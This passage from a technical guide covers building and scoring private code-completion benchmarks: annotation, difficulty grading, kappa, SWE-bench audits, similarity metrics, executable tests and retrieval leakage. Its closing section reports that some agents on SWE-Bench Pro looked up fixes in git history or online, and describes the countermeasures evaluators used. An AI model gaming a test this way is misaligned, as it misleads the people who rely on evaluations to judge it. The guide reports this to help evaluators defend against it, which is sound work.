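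Another labelling error is to leave out an equivalent source. `GetUserProfile` uses the same return codes and retry constants as the quota function, and its loop shows what each is for, so a model that sees it may not need the definitions. If the annotator records it as an alternative source for the second piece, the search in the example has found all three needed pieces. Recall rises from 0.67 to 1.00 and precision from 0.50 to 0.75, although the search results haven't changed. Without that record, the team might spend weeks improving a search that already works. The prompt can also be an equivalent source. When a file used the same outside name several times, Ding and colleagues tested only the first use, because a model could copy the later ones from earlier in the file.

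Labels also go out of date when developers move or change code. If someone adds 20 lines to the top of `kv_client.h`, a label for lines 58–63 will point to different code. A full path such as `kv_client.h::KvClient::Get` still works after that change but breaks if the function is renamed, so it is safest to record the path, the line numbers, the commit and a copy of the text. A script can then compare the copy with the current code and flag any label that no longer matches.

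A changed function is more dangerous than a moved one because its old version still looks right. Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, tested this with 17 helper functions whose parameters had changed. They gave two models either the current version or the one from just before the change, without saying which. Given only the old version, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B called the helper in the outdated way in 15 of the 17 cases and GPT-4.1 mini in 13. Neither did so when given only the current version. Providing both versions, in either order, prevented most of the errors.

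The experiment was small, and its prompts told the models to use the code provided, so ordinary tools may go wrong less often. It still shows why the labels, the reference completion and the retrieval corpus should all come from the same commit. Otherwise the search can return the wrong version of the right function and still count as a success.

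## Grading difficulty and cross-checking the annotators

Difficulty grades show whether a model with a good average score does well on everything or only on routine code. Annotators use judgement to assign both these grades and context labels, so a team also has to check how much its annotators agree.

### Asking people how hard a function is

The WeChat annotators graded each function easy or hard, depending on the complexity of the completion. Two grades are about as many as 100 functions can support, and choosing between them is quick. But Yang and colleagues don't define the boundary, so one developer might call the quota function easy because retry loops are common, while another might call it hard because it uses ten in-house names. A team can avoid this disagreement by telling annotators to assume that the programmer already has everything on the needed list, so that they grade only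 the logic.

Yang and colleagues say they graded difficulty to allow fine-grained analysis, but none of their result tables separates easy functions from hard ones, so readers can't tell whether retrieval helped more with easy or hard functions. This matters because similarity scores depend heavily on difficulty. In *PROBE* (2026), a code-generation benchmark, the average overlap in short token sequences between models' answers and the reference solutions was 0.27 for the easiest problems and 0.07 for the hardest. A benchmark's average score can therefore rise or fall just because its mix of easy and hard functions has changed.

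Grading difficulty by the time a developer would need gives the grades a unit. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers rated 1,699 issues from SWE-bench. Following OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, they estimated how long a solution would take an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the codebase. The four bands were under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours. If an issue was too vague to solve, annotators had to imagine that someone had clarified the requirements, so that a badly written task would not count as a difficult one.

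An estimate in minutes can be checked by timing engineers, unlike a grade of "hard". *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) cites a small test by the AI evaluator METR, in which engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes to fix four issues from the lowest band, estimated at 15 minutes or less. Four issues are too few to establish an error rate, and the engineers may not have known the repositories well. The annotators had also seen the developers' fix before estimating, which makes most problems look easier. In a private benchmark, annotators should write down their estimate before they see the reference completion.

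The bands still put the tasks in a sensible order. Fixes in SWE-bench Verified's lowest band changed 5 lines on average, compared with 14 in the second and 50 in the third. But the bands are too wide for single functions. OpenAI's annotators expected 77.8% of whole issues to take less than an hour, so most functions would fall in the lowest two. Limits of 5, 15 and 60 minutes would probably separate functions better.

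### Measuring features of the code

Software can grade difficulty by counting features of a task, and it gives the same answer every time. In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) measured 54 features of 45,769 tasks and used them to predict whether an agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B would succeed. Their predictions had an AUC of 0.863, where guessing gives 0.5. The most useful features were how scattered the reference fix was and the size of the repository. The wording of the issue mattered mainly for tasks of medium difficulty.

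Those two features mean little for function completion, where the model writes in one place and doesn't explore the repository. The numbers of statements, branches and function calls are better candidates. In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025), measures like these each explained up to 32% of the variation in how many models failed a problem on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, but almost none of it on HumanEval and MBPP.

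Counts also understate the difficulty of code that contains a trap. The quota function handles a missing record in one short line that adds only one branch, but a model is most likely to go wrong on that line. The counts are still worth storing next to the human grade, since they take almost no effort to collect, and any function where the two differ sharply is worth reviewing.

### Grading by model failure

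Some benchmark builders call a task hard if models fail it. *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this method for 3,920 model-written problems in 20 programming languages. A fairly weak model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, attempted each problem ten times. Chou and colleagues discarded problems the model always solved and called the rest easy if it succeeded more than five times, medium if it succeeded one to five times, and hard if it never did.

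The method needs no annotators, but it is circular if the team then uses the labels to rank the same models. Suppose models A and B each complete 60 of 100 functions correctly, and that A's successes are unrelated to B's. If the team labels the 40 functions that A failed as hard, A scores 0% on hard functions and B scores about 60%. B appears much better at difficult code, although the two models are equally good.

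Grading with a model that isn't in the ranking reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because that model has its own strengths and weaknesses. *AutoCodeBench* used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite to filter out easy problems. In a sample of the benchmark's problems, DeepSeek-V3 led OpenAI's o3 by 0.7 points before the filtering and trailed it by 2.4 points afterwards. Claude Opus 4, the best model on the full benchmark, solved 80.3% of the problems in Elixir, a fairly uncommon language, but only 40.3% of those in Python. Chou and colleagues suspect DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite was too weak in the less common languages to filter out their easy problems.

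Item response theory, a method from educational testing, uses many models and estimates their ability and the tasks' difficulty together. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, write the probability that model *j* solves task *i* as:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a_i*(*θ_j* − *b_i*)))

Here *θ_j* is the model's ability, *b_i* is the task's difficulty, and *a_i* is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. The method needs results from a range of models, and it can't reliably estimate the difficulty of a task that none of them solves. A team could estimate difficulty using older models and leave out the current candidates.

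Grades based on model performance also go out of date. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, tried to read a problem's difficulty from the internal activations of 60 models. Human grades were easier to recover than model-based ones. As they trained a small mathematics model further, its signal for human difficulty grew stronger, while its signal for model-based difficulty grew weaker.

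### Whether human grades predict model success

Human difficulty grades predict models' average results fairly well. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), all four models did well on problems that the practice site LeetCode rates easy, and worse on medium and hard ones. Liu and colleagues found a closer relationship with the time people needed. On METR's tasks, the logarithm of that time rose almost linearly with the difficulty estimated from model results (R² = 0.81), and each additional unit of difficulty meant about 2.26 times as much human time.

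METR's tasks range from single computer operations to AI research projects, and a range that wide makes a strong relationship easier to find. The relationship would probably be weaker for functions that all take between five minutes and an hour. *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026) compared models' results on LeetCode problems with the share of human submissions that were accepted, and found correlations of only 0.13 to 0.36.

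None of these studies graded functions from a company's codebase. Their results support comparing a model's average scores on easy and hard functions, but an individual function's grade poorly predicts whether a model will complete it.

### A procedure for cross-checking

Cross-checking means that annotators review one another's labels. It works best in this order:

1. Write a guide that defines every grade and gives examples close to each boundary.
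2. Run a pilot in which everyone labels the same ten or so functions, then rewrite the parts of the guide that people read differently.
3. Have the annotators label the real items independently, without seeing one another's labels or any model's results.
4. Measure agreement before anyone changes a label.
5. Discuss the disagreements, starting from each person's written reasons.
6. Let a named person settle whatever remains.
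7. Keep the original labels, the final label, the reason for any change and the version of the guide.

OpenAI's 2024 annotation followed much of this procedure. Its engineers first labelled 50 issues and used them to test applicants, who received detailed feedback. Three annotators then labelled each issue separately. They had to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and explain their main ratings, writing at least 100 characters for the questions about the issue's description and tests. Partway through, OpenAI told them to assume that a model would see any images in an issue. A team should record the date of a change like this, because earlier labels may rest on a different assumption.

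The labels have to be independent because discussion changes people's minds for reasons unrelated to the code. If the most senior developer speaks first and calls a function easy, the others may see no point in arguing. The three labels will then match but reflect only one person's judgement. Agreement measured after a discussion is close to perfect whatever the quality of the labels. Disagreement between independent labels is also useful because it may mean that the function's prompt is ambiguous.

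At WeChat, all three developers checked the labels for consistency after the initial annotation, but the paper gives no agreement figure and doesn't make clear whether more than one person labelled each function from scratch. Reviewing a colleague's label is quicker than making a new one, but a reviewer can easily accept a plausible label they would not have chosen themselves.

*The Fault in our Stars* (Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues, 2024) reports agreement between its annotators. Two of the researchers independently looked for faults in 3,566 benchmark prompts, using a shared list of fault types that they extended as they worked. A third settled the differences. The work took about 650 person-hours, or 11 minutes per prompt.

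Three people can grade all 100 functions in a private benchmark, because each grade takes only a few minutes. Context labels take much longer, so a second person can reasonably label the context of 20 or 30 functions independently and only review the first person's labels for the rest.

The team also has to decide how to combine the labels. When three annotators checked each SWE-bench task for unfairness, OpenAI kept the most severe rating, so one person's objection was enough to remove a task. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably too strict. If three annotators make mistakes independently, and each wrongly objects to 10% of sound items and notices 70% of real faults, this rule rejects 27% of the sound items and catches 97% of the faults. A majority vote rejects only 3% of the sound items but catches 78% of the faults.

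OpenAI could discard some sound issues because it had plenty. A team that has spent hours on each function should re-examine an item after even one objection and repair it if possible. For difficulty, the median of the three grades is a sensible choice.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

Suppose two annotators grade 100 functions independently:

| | Second annotator: easy | Second annotator: hard |
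|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: easy** | 50 | 10 |
| **First annotator: hard** | 10 | 30 |

They agree on 80 functions, so their observed agreement is 0.80. Some of that agreement would occur even if they graded at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p_o* − *p_e*) / (1 − *p_e*)

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance. Each annotator called 60% of the functions easy and 40% hard. By chance, both would say easy 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the time and hard 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of the time, so *p_e* is 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58, which means the annotators achieved 58% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

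By a common rule of thumb, kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial, so Siddiq and colleagues' kappa of 0.76 was substantial. The estimate in the example is imprecise because it covers only 100 functions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.42 to 0.75, so the annotators' true agreement could be barely moderate or clearly substantial. Calculating kappa separately for each of seven domains, with about 14 functions in each, would give estimates too imprecise to be useful.

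Kappa also depends on how common each grade is. If both annotators call 85 functions easy and 5 hard, and disagree on the other 10, with each calling 5 of those hard, they agree more often, on 90 functions. But chance agreement is now 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.44. A team should therefore publish the whole table of grades along with kappa.

For three annotators, the usual measure is Fleiss' kappa. It uses the same formula, but *p_o* is the average agreement over all pairs of annotators. With two grades, a function counts as 1 if all three annotators agree and as 1/3 if they split two to one, because only one of the three pairs then agrees. If the annotators all agree on 70 functions and split on 30, *p_o* is 0.70 + 0.30/3 = 0.80. If 60% of all the grades are "easy", *p_e* is again 0.52 and kappa is again 0.58. Krippendorff's alpha is a better choice when some labels are missing. It can also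 treat a disagreement between neighbouring time bands as smaller than one between distant bands.

Kappa doesn't suit context labels because annotators agree that almost everything in a codebase is irrelevant to a given function, which would push the observed agreement close to 1. Jaccard similarity avoids this by ignoring code that neither annotator marked. If one annotator marks three pieces of code for the quota function, and the other marks two of those plus `SleepMs`, they share two of the four marked pieces, so the similarity is 0.5.

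### OpenAI's audits of finished benchmarks

Careful cross-checking still misses many faults. OpenAI audited 138 often-failed SWE-bench Verified tasks and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. These faulty tasks, about 82 in number, make up 16% of the full set, and all of them had passed the strict three-person check in 2024. In the audit, at least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out.

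OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended as the replacement, and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 tasks that might be broken. OpenAI reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways.

In one review, agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, inspected each task's repository, ran its tests and studied how models had failed. Access to the repository helped them tell real gaps in a description from details that a programmer could work out from nearby code. OpenAI repeated each investigation several times, and a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. The review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the set.

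In the other review, five experienced engineers assessed each task after training on the benchmark's aims, the types of fault and difficult cases. They formed their own opinion from the description, tests and reference solution before they could see the automatic analysis. They then assigned a type and severity to each fault, and sent disagreements and uncertain cases for further review. The engineers judged 249 tasks (34.1% of the set) broken. "Not broken" wasn't the most common label for any flagged task, even the 37 that OpenAI ultimately did not count as broken.

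The reviews found four main kinds of fault:

- tests so strict that they rejected correct solutions
- descriptions that left out requirements the tests enforced
- tests that covered too little, so that incomplete solutions passed
- descriptions that pointed towards the wrong behaviour

The engineers' labels overlapped with the fault types chosen in the agent-assisted review in 74% of cases. The largest difference was over tests that covered too little. This was the engineers' most frequent label for 9.4% of the 731 tasks, while the agent-assisted review gave it to 4.1%. The engineers also found several faults in one task more often than the agent-assisted review did.

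OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because neither review looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

### Faults that carry over to function completion

All four kinds of fault can occur in a function-level benchmark, though they take different forms when the evaluator compares completions with a reference instead of running tests.

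| Fault | Form in function completion | Example with the quota function |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too strict | A correct completion scores poorly because it differs from the reference | The model writes a `while` loop instead of a `for` loop |
| Missing requirement | Neither the prompt nor the marked context contains a rule the developers followed | The comment doesn't mention the default quota for users without a record |
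| Tests cover too little | A wrong completion scores well because it closely resembles the reference | The model leaves out the `kKvNotFound` line but gets the other nine right |
| Misleading description | A comment is out of date, or the context comes from another version of the code | The comment still promises an error code for users without a record |

Missing requirements are probably the most common fault that annotators can fix, because developers write comments for colleagues who already know the rules. The reviewer should read the prompt and the needed list first, then check whether a programmer could have known to write each line of the reference completion.

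Faulty items are concentrated among those that models fail. Brand and Denain found 85 issues in SWE-bench Verified that none of five leading systems had solved. They checked 40 of these and judged 14 invalid. A team should therefore re-examine the worst failures after its first run. It should also check some high-scoring completions, since removing only the faults that lower scores makes every model look better. Reviewers shouldn't know which model produced which completion, and if they reject an item, the team has to remove it for every model.

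### Models as aids to annotators

A model's critique can help reviewers find faults, but it can also influence their judgment. Chou and colleagues built *AutoCodeBench* automatically, then had six professional annotators check it in six languages, including C++. The annotators saw each problem, its tests and a critique by DeepSeek-R1, then marked the item valid or invalid. They judged 87.6% of the items valid.

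About one item in eight was therefore faulty, and faulty items may make up a larger share of a model's failures. Claude Opus 4 solved 44.6% of the problems in those six languages, so if it failed all the faulty ones, they account for 22% of its failures. The true number of faults may also be higher, because an annotator who has just read a model's critique may overlook whatever the critique missed. OpenAI's engineers avoided this by judging each task before they saw the automatic analysis.

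Models are less useful for grading difficulty. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compared models' estimates of exam question difficulty with the difficulty students actually had. The estimates clustered at the easy end, and larger models were not reliably better. The models' estimates were also closer to one another than to the student results, so using three models instead of one would produce high agreement without much more accuracy.

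A team can still run a model over the finished labels to look for missing context, outdated comments and grades that don't fit the code. People should make the final decision on each warning. The model has to run on the company's own machines because its input includes the reference completions.

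## Running the models and scoring their completions

Once the labels are final, the team runs each model on every item and scores the completions. The run settings, how the team processes the output, and which score it uses can each change which model ranks highest.

### Fixing the run

Yang and colleagues used the same settings for every model they tested at WeChat. They set the temperature to 0, added four pieces of retrieved code and kept each prompt under 2,000 tokens. They wrote the instructions in Chinese, inside C++ comments, to match the format of the benchmark and the retrieval corpus.

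Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At 0, the model always takes the most probable token, so a second run should give almost the same completions and one run per item is enough. A real completion tool may use a higher temperature. Kier and colleagues set the temperature to 0.2 for their Pharo exercises, ran every task 20 times and averaged the results.

The output limit has to leave room for the longest reference completion. In *RAG or Fine-tuning?*, Wang and colleagues allowed 512 tokens, far more than a line of C++ needs. A model that reasons before it answers needs a much higher limit, or it may reach the limit before writing any code.

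Each type of model also needs its own prompt template. A model trained to fill gaps takes special markers around the code before and after the cursor, while a chat model takes an instruction. The template also sets the order of the retrieved code. Wang and colleagues put the most similar snippet last, next to the code to complete. A team should choose these details using functions outside the benchmark, so that it doesn't tune the template to the test items.

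The language of the instructions could affect a ranking. The Chinese prompts in the WeChat paper may have favoured the Qwen and DeepSeek models, which come from Chinese developers, over Meta's CodeLlama models. The paper has no English version of the test for comparison.

### Cleaning the output

Models often return more than the missing code. They may wrap it in formatting marks, repeat the function's signature, add an explanation or continue into another function. Suppose a model writes a 40-token completion that matches the reference exactly, followed by 60 extra tokens. Turning that output into the reference takes 60 deletions, so its edit similarity is 1 − 60/100, or 0.40.

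This problem affected Kier and colleagues' results. Their base models, which had no extra training on Pharo, tended to add stray markers and extra code. On tasks from real repositories with no added context, raw output from the base version of Qwen2.5 Coder 7B scored 26.84 on ChrF, a measure of overlap in short character sequences, and raw output from the fine-tuned version scored 60.05. When the researchers cleaned the output first, the gap shrank, though the fine-tuned models still did better.

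Both scores are worth reporting. The cleaned score measures how well a model writes the missing code, and the raw score shows how much the tool would depend on cleaning. Kier and colleagues consider cleaning impractical in an editor, because the programmer has to wait while the model generates text that the tool then discards.

For C++ function bodies, a simple rule is to remove formatting marks and any repeated part of the prompt, then keep everything up to the brace that closes the function. *CONCUR* (2026), a benchmark of multithreaded Java programs, similarly keeps the program's public class and counts an answer without one as a failure to compile. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026) warns that using one rule for every model can still be unfair to those that give long explanations or several alternatives, because the correct code may come later in the response.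 The team should save the raw outputs and, for each model, read a sample of what the rule removed.

The WeChat paper doesn't describe a cleaning step, and the output of one of its models may have needed one. The best semantic search raised OpenCoder-8B's CodeBLEU from 29.69 to 41.38 but its edit similarity only from 31.42 to 32.28. Extra text after a good completion could produce that pattern, because edit similarity penalises every added token.

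### Comparing completions with the reference

Exact match is the share of completions that are identical to the reference. In *CARET*, Wang and colleagues check only the first non-comment line, which suits line completion. Exact match is too strict to be much use for whole function bodies.

Edit similarity gives partial credit:

ES = 1 − edits / max(output length, reference length)

The number of edits is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the reference. Yang and colleagues count edits in tokens, while *CARET* counts them in characters, so their scores aren't comparable.

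To see how this works on the quota function, suppose the team cuts it just after the line that calls `kv.Get`. The reference completion then has 40 tokens:

```cpp
        if (ret == kKvOk) return ParseQuota(value, quota);
        if (ret == kKvNotFound) { *quota = kDefaultQuota; return 0; }
        SleepMs(kKvRetryDelayMs);
    }
    return kErrQuotaUnavailable;
}
```

One model copies this except that it writes `!=` instead of `==` in the first line. That is one edit, so the score is 1 − 1/40, or 0.975. But the function is now useless, because it treats every successful read as a failure and, when a read fails, tries to parse a value that isn't there.

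Another model writes this:

```cpp
        *quota = kDefaultQuota;
        if (ret == kKvNotFound) return 0;
        if (ret == kKvOk) return ParseQuota(value, quota);
        SleepMs(kKvRetryDelayMs);
    }
    return kErrQuotaUnavailable;
}
```

This version is correct. The only difference in behavior is that `*quota` may hold the default when the function returns an error, and callers should ignore the value in that case. Turning it into the reference takes 22 edits, so it scores 1 − 22/40, or 0.45.

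| Completion | Exact match | Edit similarity | Works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed condition | No | 0.975 | No |
| Correct rewrite | No | 0.45 | Yes |

Counting characters would give the broken version an even higher score, over 0.99, because it differs from the reference by one character out of more than 160.

Scoring against more than one reference helps with correct rewrites, but it does not help with the reversed condition. *PROBE* recommends at least three references per problem and keeps the highest score. The second version above would have scored 1 if the annotators had included it as a reference.

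CodeBLEU tries to capture structure as well as wording. It is a weighted average of four parts:

CodeBLEU = 0.25·*N* + 0.25·*W* + 0.25·*A* + 0.25·*D*

*N* is the overlap in short token sequences, and *W* is the same overlap with more weight on important tokens. *A* measures how well the syntax trees match, and *D* measures the match in data flow, which is how values pass from one variable to another. Yang and colleagues weighted the four parts equally. *PROBE* gives *N* and *W* 0.1 each and *A* and *D* 0.4 each, because earlier research found that these weights agreed best with human judgement. A completion that scores 0.3 on both *N* and *W* and 0.6 on both *A* and *D* has a CodeBLEU of 0.45 with equal weights and 0.54 with *PROBE*'s, so a CodeBLEU score is hard to interpret unless the team also publishes the weights.

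CodeBLEU would not catch the reversed condition either. Changing `==` to `!=` leaves the syntax tree and the data flow almost unchanged, so the broken function would still score close to 1.

### How well similarity tracks correctness

*CONCUR* compared CodeBLEU with actual correctness for 23 models on 115 problems. To decide whether a program was correct, it used Java PathFinder, a tool that explores the different orders in which a program's threads can run. Four of the models show how far the two measures can diverge:

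| Model | Correct on one attempt | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.4% | 0.576 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.8% | 0.579 |
| WizardCoder 33B | 41.7% | 0.458 |
| Zephyr 7B | 3.5% | 0.531 |

Zephyr almost never wrote a correct program, yet it beat WizardCoder on CodeBLEU and scored within 0.05 of GPT-5. Across all 23 models, the correlation between CodeBLEU and correctness is about 0.72. CodeBLEU can therefore separate a group of strong models from a group of weak ones, but it can easily rank two individual models in the wrong order. *PROBE* also found that CodeBLEU broadly agreed with test results when averaged by model.

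Similarity is less reliable for single completions. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) examined a model that translates assembly code, the low-level instructions a compiler produces, back into source code. The researchers recompiled each translation, measured how similar the new assembly was to the original, and used checksums to test whether the program still worked. Programs with a similarity above 0.9 often failed, while programs below 0.7 often worked.

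Researchers had found much the same in 2021 for ordinary code generation, which is closer to completing C++ functions than translating assembly is. According to the survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), incorrect programs often had higher BLEU scores than correct ones. BLEU is the token-overlap measure that CodeBLEU extends.

### Making private code executable

Unit tests avoid this problem because they call the completed function with chosen inputs and check what it does. Many studies of completion in real repositories don't use them because the code is hard to run. *Green AI* (2026), a study of the cost of code completion, ran tests on small self-contained problems but used similarity for repository tasks, because testing those would have required building complete software systems. *Next Edit Prediction* (2025) had the same difficulty and used a language model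 as a judge, along with several kinds of matching. If a team uses a model as a judge, people need to check a sample of its verdicts.

A company has an advantage here, because it can already build its own code. To make an item executable, the team needs to:

1. Create a container image with the compiler, the libraries and the code at the item's commit, and confirm that the program builds without a network connection.
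2. Replace outside services with simple stand-ins. The quota function needs a fake key-value store that returns whatever status code the test asks for, and a fake `SleepMs` that returns at once.
3. Write a test for each behaviour. Here that means a normal read, a missing record, a read that fails once and then succeeds, and a read that always fails.
4. Run the reference completion many times, and repair any test that doesn't pass every time.
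5. Break the reference on purpose, for example by reversing a condition, and confirm that a test fails.
6. Insert each model's completion, compile it and run the tests with a time limit.

Skipping the fourth step can make the results worthless. *In Line with Context* (2026) rejected test-based scores for its repository tasks because they varied considerably between runs. If the same completion gets different results, the test or its environment is at fault.

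The fifth step shows how much the tests can catch. *PROBE*'s tests ran 97.1% of the lines in a sample of reference solutions and detected 88.6% of deliberately introduced mistakes. Even careful automatic checks let some wrong code through. When *CONCUR*'s researchers read 115 of the programs that had passed, they judged nine incorrect. The risk is similar for WeChat's coroutine code, where a fault may appear only when tasks run in a certain order.

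It also helps to record why each completion failed. *PROBE* separates wrong answers, crashes, timeouts, code that doesn't compile and responses with no code. A model whose code often fails to compile may need better retrieval, while one whose code compiles but gives wrong answers probably has trouble with the logic.

If a model makes several attempts at each item, the usual score is pass@*k*, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes:

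pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here *n* is the number of attempts the model made, *c* is the number that passed, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. If 5 of 20 attempts pass, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@3 is 0.60. The choice of *k* can change how models rank. On *CONCUR*, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than GPT-4o with one attempt (66.1% to 60.0%) but lower with three (73.9% to 82.6%). Pass@1 is the relevant score for an editor that shows one suggestion at a time.

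Items that share more of their environment need less storage and setup work. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built a separate container for each of the benchmark's 731 tasks. The images took up 2.3 terabytes, or about 3 gigabytes each. A hundred functions from one company's codebase could share most of an image, so most of the work would be writing the tests and stand-ins.

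A team that can't write tests for every item can write them for 20 or 30 functions and check whether similarity scores agree with the test results. It can also compile every completion without running it. The compiler will reject calls to functions that don't exist and many wrong arguments, but it will accept a reversed condition.

### The WeChat experiment

Yang and colleagues used the hand-annotated benchmark to compare ways of searching a company's code. They drew the retrieval corpus from 1,669 internal repositories and tested 26 open models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores apply to that generation.

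In identifier-based retrieval, the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct lists the names whose definitions would help complete an unfinished function, and the system fetches those definitions from an index. The researchers tested message formats, class definitions, function declarations and full function definitions separately.

Similarity-based retrieval looks for other functions that resemble the unfinished one. One way to do this is BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query:

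Score(*q*, *f*) = Σ IDF(*t*) · *tf*·(*k* + 1) / (*tf* + *k*·(1 − *b* + *b*·*len*/*avg*))

The sum covers every token *t* in the query *q*. *tf* is the number of times *t* appears in the function *f*, *len* is the function's length, *avg* is the average length, and *k* and *b* are constants. IDF is higher for rare tokens, so sharing `MakeQuotaKey` adds far more to the sum than sharing `return`.

The other way is semantic search. A model turns each function into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the search returns the functions whose embeddings are closest to the query's. This can find a similar retry loop even if all its names are different. GTE-Qwen gave the best overall results of the four embedding models tested.

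The table shows CodeBLEU and edit similarity, both multiplied by 100, for two of the models.

| Added context | DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.23 / 54.85 | 38.05 / 57.89 |
| Function definitions | 42.24 / 61.75 | 42.23 / 60.44 |
| Similar functions, BM25 | 55.14 / 68.55 | 55.76 / 68.89 |
| Similar functions, GTE-Qwen | 60.28 / 73.11 | 60.79 / 71.34 |
| Similar functions, both searches | 63.62 / 75.26 | 63.73 / 72.25 |

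Similar functions helped far more than definitions did. The two searches, BM25 and GTE-Qwen, also complemented each other, with no results in common for 64 of the 100 test functions. With both searches, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model roughly matched DeepSeek-V3, which is about 20 times larger.

Retrieval with GTE-Qwen raised both scores for 22 of the 26 models, but CodeLlama-70B's CodeBLEU fell from 22.50 to 16.26. Combining the searches also lowered some models' scores. DeepSeek-Coder-7B scored 44.44 on CodeBLEU with GTE-Qwen alone and 29.63 with both searches. A few of the paper's BM25 scores differ between tables, although DeepSeek-V3's are consistent.

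The scores measure only similarity to the reference, so similar functions could raise them without making completions more correct, because those functions contain the company's naming and layout as well as its logic. House style alone probably doesn't explain the gains, though. Snippets found with CodeBERT, an older embedding model, came from the same codebase but raised DeepSeek-V3's scores only to 38.13 and 58.64. Wang and colleagues' line-completion study of WeChat code included a more direct control. Adding random snippets lowered the average exact match from 24.79% to 24.16%, whereas adding snippets found with BM25 raised it to 53.76%.

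Yang and colleagues also had three developers from their group, none of them authors of the paper, rate three models' completions of 52 randomly chosen functions. The developers scored each completion from 1 to 5 and could mark it as having faulty logic, missing outside code or calls to functions that don't exist. Completions based on both searches had the highest average ratings for all three models. About 52% of the errors were in the logic, which better retrieval may not fix.

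The survey is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. The developers could see the original code while rating, and a 5 meant near-perfect alignment with it, so they too might have marked down correct completions that were written differently. The paper doesn't report how often the developers agreed.

### Answers in the retrieval corpus

If the function a model has to complete is also in the retrieval corpus, the search can put the answer in the prompt, and the item then tests whether the model can copy. This is easy to overlook because the test functions and the corpus usually come from the same codebase. *Building A Coding Assistant via the Retrieval-Augmented Language Model* (2024) describes the basic precaution of removing the target code and its documentation from the corpus.

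The WeChat paper says that the researchers removed duplicate snippets from the corpus, but not that they removed the 100 target functions. Another of its experiments suggests that the corpus didn't contain exact copies of them. Yang and colleagues repeated the searches using each whole function as the query, including the part the model had to write. If an exact copy had been in the corpus, BM25 would almost certainly have returned it, and DeepSeek-V3 could have copied the answer from its prompt. Its edit similarity should then have been close to 100, but it was only 73.70. With GTE-Qwen, using the whole function lowered the score slightly, from 73.11 to 71.02.

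This suggests that the searches weren't returning exact copies, but it is an inference from averages. If ten of the functions had copies in the corpus and scored 100, the other 90 would need to average only 70.8 for the overall average to be 73.70.

A team can check its own corpus directly:

1. Delete each target function from the corpus by its path.
2. Standardise the spacing of every remaining function and compute a hash of it, then look for hashes that match a target. *MHRC-Bench* uses this method to keep its test and training sets apart. It hashes the surrounding code too, but a corpus of separate functions needs a hash of each function alone.
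3. Search for near-duplicates with placeholder names, since changing a single character changes the hash.
4. Save the snippets that each search returns, compare them with the reference completion, and read the closest matches.

A close match belongs in the corpus if another team wrote it before the target existed, because a real completion tool could have found it. A copy made from the target later is a leak and should be left out. Version history usually shows which came first.

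Deleting the function may not be enough. *SpecAgent* points out that other files can still contain calls to the function and tests for it, which normally wouldn't exist until a programmer had written the function. For the quota function, a leftover test might show that a user without a record gets the default quota and a return value of 0.

To measure the effect, the researchers ran the same retrieval agent on two versions of each repository. One lacked only the target function. In the other, an automatic agent had also removed the function's callers, imports and related comments. Qwen3-8B passed the tests for 30.92% of the functions with these clues left in and 27.86% without them. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B passed 34.29% and 27.96%, respectively.

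The cleaned repositories were artificial, but a company has its code's real commit history. If a recent commit added the target function, the team can build the corpus from the code just before that commit and check the context label against the same version. For older functions, removing the callers and tests from the current code is easier. A team whose developers write the calling code or tests first could reasonably keep them, except for the tests it uses for scoring.

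### Models with tools

A model that can run commands may find the answer without the retrieval system. When CAIS tested agents on SWE-Bench Pro, some used `git` commands to find the fix in the project's history, and others looked for the corrected code online. CAIS moved the real history to a hidden folder, gave the agent a new repository with a single commit, and blocked GitHub's addresses. It warned that stronger models might still get around these measures.

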